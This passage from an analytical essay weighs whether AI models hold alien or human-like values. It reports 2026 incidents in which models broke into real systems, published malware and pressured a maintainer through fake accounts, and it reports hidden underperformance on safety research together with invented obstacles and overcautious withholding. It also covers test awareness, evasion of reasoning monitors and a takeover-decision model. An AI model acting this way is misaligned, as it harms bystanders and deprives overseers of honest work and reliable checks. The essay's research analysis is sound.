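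One way to look for the alien agent, or shoggoth, is to remove the chat formatting in which the Assistant normally appears. When the Anthropic researchers gave a Claude model a request for a poem about cats without this formatting, the model continued it as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file. They saw no goals, strange or otherwise, only more predicted text. This is some evidence against the shoggoth, though a patient one might not reveal its goals in response to such a request.

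In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted what a user would write after tossing a coin. Heads meant that the model would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant that it must plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. In one version, it gave heads 88% and tails 1%, while the pretrained model it was built from was usually close to even. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicted the user's text as well as what it wrote as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think that this settles which view is right. But if the model has preferences separate from those of the Assistant character, they seem to include the same aversion to poisoning cities.

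Critics of the actress comparison also ask why training would produce a model that secretly schemes. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the next small piece of text, and secret long-term goals don't help with that. This argument is strong for prediction but weaker for newer models, which developers also train on long tasks that reward planning ahead and overcoming obstacles.

### Whether kindness needs a human history

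Yudkowsky and Soares also have a theory of why people are kind. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another and, because their brains were much alike, could use the shortcut of imagining being the other person. The imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, which is why we wince when we see somebody drop a rock on their toe. On this account, sympathy and eventually a more general kindness came from such accidents.

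An AI can't predict a person's pain by imagining its own, because it doesn't start with a brain or body like ours. It must learn about people from the outside, and it could become extremely good at predicting pain without anything in it that corresponds to wincing. Soares similarly argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that there are many ways to serve the purpose kindness served for our ancestors without being kind.

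Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Christian belief that God made all people with an important role in ending most slavery, and doubt that people would have come to care about everyone whatever course history took. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to the same events. They therefore reject the idea of raising an AI like a child, since a human upbringing works only because of how a human brain responds to it. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear *spontaneously* in an AI than in an alien species.

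Human kindness evolved spontaneously, but AI developers are deliberately trying to make models kind, and they can draw on the results of human history. A model can be trained on what the abolitionists wrote without having lived through the abolition of slavery. If the aim is to reproduce some of what human kindness does, how humans became kind may not matter much.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares can also be used to support this reply. They point out that a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs, and conclude that an AI needn't have human feelings to do what humans do. By the same reasoning, an AI might not need human empathy to avoid hurting people. It would need something else that had the same effect, and nobody has shown that present methods supply it. But a lack of human empathy doesn't prove that an AI can't avoid hurting people.

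The point about brains is harder to answer. Las Casas could move the Spanish king because the king already feared God and could imagine suffering. A model can learn every word of Las Casas's argument as a fact about what persuades people and still not be moved by it, just as a tone-deaf scholar can know everything about Mozart without being moved by the music. Text can pass on an argument without passing on the concern that makes it persuasive. Post-training might create that concern, but training on text alone doesn't guarantee it.

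Accepting the contingency argument also makes the conquests less useful as a warning about AI. If human sympathy is an accident of our ancestry, then so is the partiality that drove the conquerors, and an AI might lack both.

### How much post-training changes

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models through this stage and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The models' opinions changed early and fast. With one set of examples, the probability that a small Llama model gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. With another set, that probability hardly rose, and the model gave more answers in favour of immigration.

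People chose both sets of examples, but probably no one chose the opinions, which is roughly what nostalgebraist meant by thoughtless choices. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutral answers came from the older OpenAI model whose conversations made up the first set, because that model tended to avoid taking sides.

Models then usually learn from pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. With standard sets of pairs, this training changed the models' opinions little, because the better and worse answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs that differed clearly in values, the opinions could change again. These results are encouraging for developers who want to shape what a model says, but they concern only the opinions a model expresses, and opinions that change so easily in one direction may change just as easily in another.

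Developers also rely more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers or actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The training-data reply depends on how much this changes a model. Values inherited from human text may last if reinforcement learning mostly draws out what the text put there, but if it can build new goals from nothing, the text is only a starting point. The clearest example of building from nothing is a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so any aims it has did not come from us.

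For language models, the evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning only strengthens existing behavior. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that it strengthened answers a model already gave some of the time, and failed where the starting probability was zero. In one test, one version of a model began with a 42.8% chance of producing the target text, which gave training plenty to reinforce, while two versions that began at zero never produced it. However, Marks and colleagues cite work in which small pretrained models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect training to reuse the characters a model already has where it can, as evolution turned the same ancestral forelimb into hands, wings and flippers. They expect this to become less certain as reinforcement learning grows, although they noticed no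 decline in the theory's usefulness during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal.

*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a 2026 forum post, is more pessimistic. It imagines a model that has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. Weak reinforcement learning might just make the model more like Alice. But under strong reinforcement learning, models' written reasoning can become hard for people to read, and the post takes this as a sign that training is no longer choosing among human characters. That may not follow, since a doctor's notes can be illegible to everyone else without any change in her concern for her patients. Unreadable reasoning does, however, make it harder to check whether the concern is still there.

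Kokotajlo describes a more gradual danger in the discussion of *The persona selection model*, where he quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In the scenario, a company successfully trains a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, then trains it heavily on long, difficult tasks. Honesty sometimes gets in the way of these tasks, so the model's idea of honesty loosens until it no longer counts convenient phrasing as lying. Meanwhile, the model learns to gather information and resources in order to be a better assistant, and after enough practice it pursues them for their own sake. In Kokotajlo's account, the Assistant itself changes until it no longer resembles anyone in the training text, rather than hiding an alien from the start.

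A model could begin with human concepts and a decent, human-like character and still drift away from human values through ordinary success at its work. Something similar happens to people. A man who starts saving for his retirement can come to value saving for its own sake and end up unable to spend anything. *AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that this will happen to models, but it identifies a real gap in the training-data reply, which explains a model's initial values much better than its later ones.

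*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, another forum post from 2026, argues that the gap would be fatal for superintelligent AI even if the persona selection model is correct today. Human writing contains no real superintelligences, so a model that became one would have to extend its character without an example to follow, under a training process quite unlike human learning. The post compares reinforcement learning to solving endless programming problems while being rewarded with heroin and punished with electric shocks, and argues that no person would choose to grow wiser that way.

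A commenter replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. That is true, but it mostly makes human enhancement look worse. Another commenter doubted that a model would ever have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, because training would raise its abilities gradually and its existing motives would mostly persist. If so, developers who instil real concern for people early have a good chance of keeping it. But if a model had only learned to display concern to its examiners, that disposition would persist too, and its real motives might show only once it had enough power to disregard what the examiners thought.

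## What the behaviour of language models shows

Language models now work on their own for hours at a time with tools that reach real computer systems, so people can check claims about the models' values against their behaviour. In 2026 several models harmed or tried to harm outsiders. Such a case is relevant to the historical analogies only if there is some evidence of why the model did it, because a model could ignore people out of haste rather than because it has a strange final goal.

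Imagine an AI that books hotels for a company's staff. The table shows three ways it might go wrong.

| Kind of evidence | What the booking AI does | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Alien goals | It keeps choosing rooms with prime numbers, at extra cost, and hides this from the travellers | A final goal that people do not have and nobody assigned |
| Human-like but harmful motives | It forgets a booking and claims that the hotel lost it | A familiar fault, such as dodging blame |
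| Correct moral judgement that does not govern action | It answers, when asked, that cancelling a stranger's room to free one up is wrong, and then cancels one | Understanding without enough concern |

A model might ignore its own moral judgement to pursue either a strange goal or an ordinary one, so a single case can belong in two rows. Alien goals should be recognisable because they persist from task to task. If the staff stopped travelling, an AI that wanted prime numbers would look for them elsewhere, while one that only wanted to complete bookings would have nothing left to do.

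By this test, the experiments on training text show little sign of alien goals. The models that turned malicious after learning to write insecure code sounded like human villains. The Claude model that said its secret goal was to make paperclips was repeating a human story about AI, and nobody has reported that it tried to make them. The opinions that Bhatia and colleagues saw shift during post-training were ordinary human opinions about immigration and abortion. But these experiments mostly test how models answer questions, which is weaker evidence of their goals than how they act over a long task.

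### How hard models pursue a goal

An AI's goals matter little unless it pursues them with some persistence. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model has to choose two blocks from up to five and build the tallest tower it can. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of roughly 10%, so a diligent model measures every block several times.

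Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀).

R is the model's average score, and R₀ is the average score from choosing at random. R\* is the score the model would get if it fully used the abilities it showed when the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

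Most of the models scored less than 1. They were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

This is some evidence that those models don't pursue any goal single-mindedly. However, the formula measures effort towards a goal that the experimenters chose, and a model with aims of its own might put less effort into that one. The tests also date from March and April 2025, and some later models have pursued an assigned goal far too hard.

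### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other people's computer systems without permission. Each took place during an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not list which systems were off limits. The four incidents took place over seven runs, and in each run a single copy of a model worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

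Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's, and attacked it. When investigators reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it had reached a full replica. It stopped once it recognised the mistake, but this may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

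Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software on the public site where people get most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, one of them leaked credentials, and the model used those to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, like the cook who boils lobsters because she thinks they feel nothing, correcting the mistake would have stopped it. Investigators tested this by editing the evidence the model had seen and rerunning it from points within the episode. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the rest of the episode were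 also much more likely to think it came from a real system. The model's conclusion that nothing was real therefore seems to have depended on its task, which that conclusion allowed it to continue.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses "recklessness" for the readiness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both are familiar from the history of the conquests, but colonists who believed what suited them had an income to protect. As far as anyone knows, Mythos 5 had nothing to gain from the exercise except finishing it.

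Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. On this account, the incidents suggest human-like but harmful motives, and the closest cause of disregard is the factory owner's indifference. The outsiders' systems were useful for the task, and the models gave too little weight to the systems' owners.

Anthropic was judging its own products, which is a reason for caution. But its September account was harsher than its July account, in which it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, with access to the transcripts and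 Anthropic's staff.

A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. Only about 9 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and even fewer would have given a model an incentive to misuse it, so the result does not mean that the behaviour occurs once in a hundred million runs.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

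The clearest case of moral judgement failing to govern action comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it chose these conditions to find out what the models could do if somebody misused them. Some agents began to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

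In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project that it had mistaken for part of the test, and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a journalist's account, reports that the model had earlier ruled out one approach because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later wrote that the consequences were "genuine", but carried on. The attack failed.

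The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a follow-up investigation that AISI published in October. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, but the edits did not make it attack less often.

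Mythos 5 also often gave invalid reasons for thinking that a target was simulated, but never gave invalid reasons for thinking that one was real. If it had simply been confused, it would probably have made mistakes in both directions, so confusion alone is an unlikely explanation.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own analysis of the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The behaviour therefore depended on something about this model, presumably in its training, and not on the situation alone.

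OpenAI's models have shown a similar gap between judgement and action. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI later cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation.

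AISI's analysis covers only cybersecurity, where the models' instructions already tell them to break into something, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary use. But the problem may be wider. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, reasoned its way into fixing prices during a business test after describing price-fixing as unethical.

Thorstad took some comfort from the correct moral answers he got from GPT-4o, but these findings weaken that evidence. Mythos 5 also often gave the correct answer when researchers asked about its attack, but that answer did not predict what it would do in the middle of a task. It may have known which answer people expected, or it may have had some real concern for the target that was too weak to compete with the task. The experiment doesn't show which. In either case, asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out how it will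 treat people in its way.

### Ethical doubts and hidden underperformance

Moral doubts sometimes seem to affect what a model does, though not always openly. In the summer of 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says that a project on measuring sabotage by AI models stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

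OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks from the same code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. A hidden checklist measured how much of the work the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety description and 16% under the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI recalculated the gap after leaving out certain runs:

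| Runs counted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out runs in which the model wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also leaving out runs in which it expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Open refusals and written decisions to hold back explain little of the gap. Nearly all the rest disappears when runs that contain even brief ethical doubt are excluded, so doubt is probably connected to the poor work, though something else about those runs might cause both. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that Astra is overcautious about tasks that look dangerous, such as training another model to evade monitoring.

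In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi collects researchers' disagreements about why the model underperformed. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks the model is uncomfortable with training other models to misbehave, and sees no grand scheme to thwart safety work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, objects that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

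Nanda is right that discomfort doesn't excuse the concealment, and roon accepted that the behaviour was misaligned. But in all these readings the model's motive is very human. An employee who thinks a job is improper and doesn't want to argue with his manager may say nothing and neglect it. OpenAI searched the model's written reasoning and found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, although OpenAI cannot rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

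The behaviour also occurs in everyday use, but rarely. OpenAI found that the model wrote down a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capability requests. The true rates could be higher, because in the coding test most of the gap remained in runs where the model had written no such decision.

Earlier models more often objected openly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in the models they tested, but some of the models frequently refused safety research tasks. When a model refuses, the researcher knows to use another model or do the work by hand, whereas hidden underperformance can lead her to conclude that a good method doesn't work.

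Astra seems to have acquired the habit during reinforcement learning, when the gap grew from about zero to 6 points. OpenAI also found that one automatic grader used in that training gave relatively better marks to quiet withholding than to open refusal or full help, though it has not established that this grader was responsible. This resembles the danger Kokotajlo described, in which a model becomes less honest during later training. The case is much milder than his scenario, but it shows that a disposition absent at the start of reinforcement learning can appear by the end, which is the weak point of the training-data reply.

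### Carlsmith's claim a year later

Before these incidents, Carlsmith had sorted the worst behaviour seen in AI models by its apparent motive. Models had deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. He thought they had mostly done so for reasons that people can easily understand, such as being helpful, preventing harm, finishing a task or playing a different human-like character. Some may have valued survival or power for its own sake. He claimed in 2025 that no especially worrying case yet showed an AI going rogue in pursuit of goals that seem strange, but added that this could change fast.

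The 2026 cases are more serious, but they don't refute this claim. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and Astra was apparently uneasy about its work. Nobody found a model neglecting its task to pursue a private interest, or an odd pursuit that carried over from one task to the next. The claim that models have already been caught acting on alien goals goes beyond the evidence.

The claim is now less comforting, though. A person who broke into a stranger's database to complete a practice exercise would puzzle us, because they would be giving an ordinary goal unusual weight relative to other people's interests. An AI with this simple kind of value divergence, caring about finishing its work as most people do but hardly at all about bystanders, can be dangerous without having alien values.

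The claim also depends heavily on what models write while they reason. Anthropic found reasons to distrust this writing in the case of Mythos 5, which admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state warranted. Carlsmith himself finds some models' written reasoning creepy, and thinks their motives might well look alien if we understood them better. None of these investigations would have detected a strange goal that a model never wrote about and that happened to require the same actions as the task.

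Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ambition, which is how much it wants the power it could gain by going rogue, from its inhibition, which is how averse it is to the means of gaining it. The 2026 incidents look like failures of inhibition and show little sign of ambition like Cortés's. The models are more like the engineer at the anthill, who has a job to do and doesn't let the ants stop her.

This gives the ant analogy more support. Some models now seem to combine a strong drive to finish a task with weak concern for those in the way. The same combination may cause the engineer's disregard for the ants, and this is the kind of similarity that Hesse's standard requires. However, investigators learned this from the models' transcripts and hundreds of reruns, so the analogy illustrates the finding well but isn't evidence for it.

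### Capability and disregard

The analogies suggest that a party disregards others more as it becomes more capable. The measurements from 2026 are mixed. Among the OpenAI models in AISI's simulations, the newer models attacked more often, and GPT-5.5 made no attacks in a smaller set of tests. But in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

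In a separate analysis of its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat at least occasionally, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly shape this behaviour. Anthropic's results also suggest that training matters. The company could not trace biased reasoning to a single cause, but found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it.

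These findings count against a simple law that more capable models show more disregard for others. They fit better with the view that developers can make the problem better or worse, sometimes without meaning to. Capability still affects how much harm follows. For example, a model with little regard for others is no threat to a stranger's database if it cannot write working attack code.

### Why good behaviour so far proves little

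Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, which weakens the encouraging results but mostly not the alarming ones. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, GPT-6 Astra wrote about being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports from OpenAI's documentation that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows still more signs of this awareness and is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

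A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's recreated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate of harmful actions could therefore overstate how often they would harm real people. It could also understate it, if they behaved well in some of the other 70% of cases because they had recognised a test.

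A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that the chance of value divergence is 0.3, and that a model without it passes a set of safety tests 99% of the time. If a model whose values diverge can't recognise the tests, it might pass only 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of divergence would then fall to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

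But if a model whose values diverge recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.28, so the good result that was strong evidence in the first case is almost no evidence here.

Tests can also miss a problem because nobody thought to look for it. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In later trials, Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

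In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

A low risk today would not show that language models have good values, because they are not yet far more capable than people. A model that can't overpower anyone has little opportunity to show how it would treat people it could overpower, and no experiment has yet observed a system with that much power. Similarly, Cortés's treaties with the Tlaxcalans were poor evidence of his intentions in the first years after he landed, because he still needed their soldiers.

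## Whether partly shared values would protect the weaker party

If training on human writing works fairly well, the first AI able to overpower people might have roughly human values. Someone who compares AI with the conquistadors could reply that the Spaniards had human values too. This is a dilemma for anyone who hopes that AI's resemblance to us will keep us safe. The worry about alien values returns if AI is unlike us, but an AI that resembles us may be partial to itself or its own side, as the conquistadors were when they used their power to subjugate others.

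The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because human values include impartial concern as well as partiality, and developers can try to instil the concern without the partiality. To be partial, an AI would also need a group to favour. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's essays points out that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from forming one. AIs might be just as divided. Another commenter replied that unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side, the result will probably look much the same to us. The Spaniards' quarrels with one another did not save the Incas, which supports this reply.

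An AI might also have nearly all of our values but get a few slightly wrong. Yudkowsky has long argued that this could be about as bad for us as alien values.

### How slightly wrong goals could ruin the future

Yudkowsky calls human value fragile because he thinks some of its many parts are so important that losing just one of them could make the future worthless. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online companion to their book, he and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. An AI that valued happy behaviour but not consciousness might fill the universe with machines that acted happy but felt nothing.

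A calculation with invented numbers shows how caring about only part of what people value can be nearly harmless in a weak AI and disastrous in a strong one. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and novelty, and people value the amount of pleasure multiplied by the amount of novelty. An even split is best, and is worth 50 × 50 = 2,500. Now suppose an AI that cares only about pleasure can move units from novelty to pleasure. If it can move just 10, the result is worth 60 × 40 = 2,400, a 4% loss that people might not notice. If it can move all 50, the result is worth 100 × 0 = 0.

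In his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith traces the argument to a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Two goals can agree in ordinary situations but diverge in extreme ones, and a powerful optimiser searches for extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

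How much is lost depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the AI undervalues novelty instead of ignoring it, and maximises pleasure<sup>0.9</sup> × novelty<sup>0.1</sup>. It then chooses 90 units of pleasure and 10 of novelty, which people value at 900, or 36% of the best result. The loss is large but not total. Carlsmith similarly says that the argument isn't airtight, and that its defenders need to explain when and why pursuing two similar goals leads to very different outcomes.

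Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with some human-like values differs from an AI with all of our values at a low weight. They expect training to produce the first kind at best. They don't expect a near miss, such as an AI that lacks only our value of novelty, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost certainly notice the gap and fix it. They use that thought experiment to argue that shared values don't add up in a simple way, so acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% safe.

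### Whether AI might care a tiny bit

A superintelligent AI might control so many resources that people could live well on a tiny share of them. It would need to care about us only slightly to leave us that share. Yudkowsky and Soares think that making an AI care even this much is almost as hard as aligning it fully, because it would have to care "in precisely the right way".

One reason is that preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first. A wish to see "free people getting what they want" could also mean many things. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise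 for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

In an exchange reproduced in the forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that humans, the one highly intelligent species we know of, do care a little about weaker creatures. He thinks people collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on what those creatures want. Language models learn to imitate kind people and are rewarded for seeming kind, which he considers at least as promising a start as evolution gave us.

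Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours. Christiano draws the opposite lesson. If ten unrelated things each made us a little kinder, kindness has many possible sources, and other minds will probably have some of their own. He accepts that AI might turn out less kind than humans, but calls a roughly 0% chance of kindness "a joke". He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

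Soares answers that people don't care about weaker creatures in the way Christiano's argument requires. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, he would spend it on that instead. Las Casas similarly cared about indigenous Americans and still wanted them to become Christians. An AI might be kind to us in this way and remake us according to its own ideals.

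Christiano has the better argument about survival. If keeping people alive requires almost no sacrifice from an AI, then almost any concern for them could be enough, and claiming that training will produce none requires a lot of confidence. Soares himself was unsure whether to go above 90%. But his fish example gives good reason to doubt that slight concern would give people a future they would choose. Slight concern is also easy to outweigh when protection requires a larger sacrifice, as it does for Grauer's gorillas.

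### Whether the argument condemns future humans too

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the economist Robin Hanson applies their argument to our descendants. He divides future people into a small group, "us", and a much larger one, "them". Culture and selection will change what they want in ways we can't predict, and they will be more powerful than us. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, they will therefore kill us and create a worthless future, so we should prevent any large group of changed descendants from existing. Hanson thinks this conclusion is absurd, and that the argument therefore proves too much.

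Some people answered Hanson that AI would change faster than people do. He replied that human culture already changes values quickly. A commenter argued instead that good things survive when people who love them deliberately make others who love them too. The commenter compared this to engineers who understand an engine and can change its design without ruining it, whereas random changes to the blueprint will stop it working. This is a good reply where someone is guiding the changes, but Hanson's point is largely that nobody is guiding culture, and the comparison gives no reassurance about unguided change.

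In 2024, Carlsmith discussed an earlier version of Hanson's view. Hanson had accused people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or fearing it for being different. He expected AIs to fill human roles and obey human laws, and he expected future humans' values to drift far from ours. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for his expectation about AIs. He argues that AIs could fit into the human economy without having human values, and that laws that protect people may not bind AIs that hold most of the physical power.

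The second half troubles Carlsmith more. If future humans would have values that horrified us even after full reflection, that seems to be a reason to steer their values, but he is uncomfortable with such control. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they hadn't made us more like them. If Aristotle would have come to see on reflection that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

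The fragility argument also applies to people alive now. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless bliss in a machine that simulated a good life, which Yudkowsky considers a disaster. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. Ordinary partiality also makes people's values differ, since each person wants good things for themselves. If every small difference is fatal once somebody optimises hard enough, most people are as dangerous to one another as a paperclip maximiser. Someone might even have reason to distrust her future self, because reading a good book or falling in love could change her values.

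Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, because he thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. The obvious defence of the fragility argument is that AIs differ from us much more than we differ from one another, which he grants. But its defenders then have to specify how much difference is too much, and explain why an AI trained on human writing would exceed that threshold when the strangest humans don't. Nobody has yet done this convincingly. The comparison with humans also suggests that a more practical response to fragile values is to avoid giving anyone unchecked power over the future.

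### Refusing power instead of having perfect goals

Carlsmith develops this response in his 2025 essay on human-like motives, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He grants that slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a nearly worthless future if an AI optimised for them hard enough, and that present methods won't get such goals exactly right. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI.

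Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could safely let it run the future without correction. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but somehow doesn't kill people or take over. Carlsmith wants something close to a corrigible AI, one that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power, resist shutdown or escape control. He notes that even a sovereign with perfect goals would take over the world, though it would do good things afterwards.

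Besides ambition and inhibition, he considers an AI's satisfaction, meaning how content it is with the best option that leaves people in control, and its aversion to a failed attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange wants will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that this want might still lose to the others. A rough way to write the choice is that the AI attempts a takeover only if

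*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *F* + *I*.

*p* is the AI's chance of success, and *A* is how much it prefers the result of a takeover to its best permitted option. *F* is how bad it considers failure, and *I* is its aversion to the means. If *A* = 10, *F* = 6 and *I* = 4, then with an even chance of success the left side is 5 and the right side is 7, so the AI doesn't try. With a 99% chance, the left side is 9.9 and the right side is about 4.1, so it tries. If *I* were 10, it wouldn't try even with a 99% chance.

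People can therefore get some safety by limiting what an AI can do, and some by making failure worse for it or obedience more attractive. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends making AIs very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. None of this requires an AI to share our values. But a much more capable AI would have little fear of failure, so people's safety would depend almost entirely on inhibition.

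### Why refusal may tolerate more error

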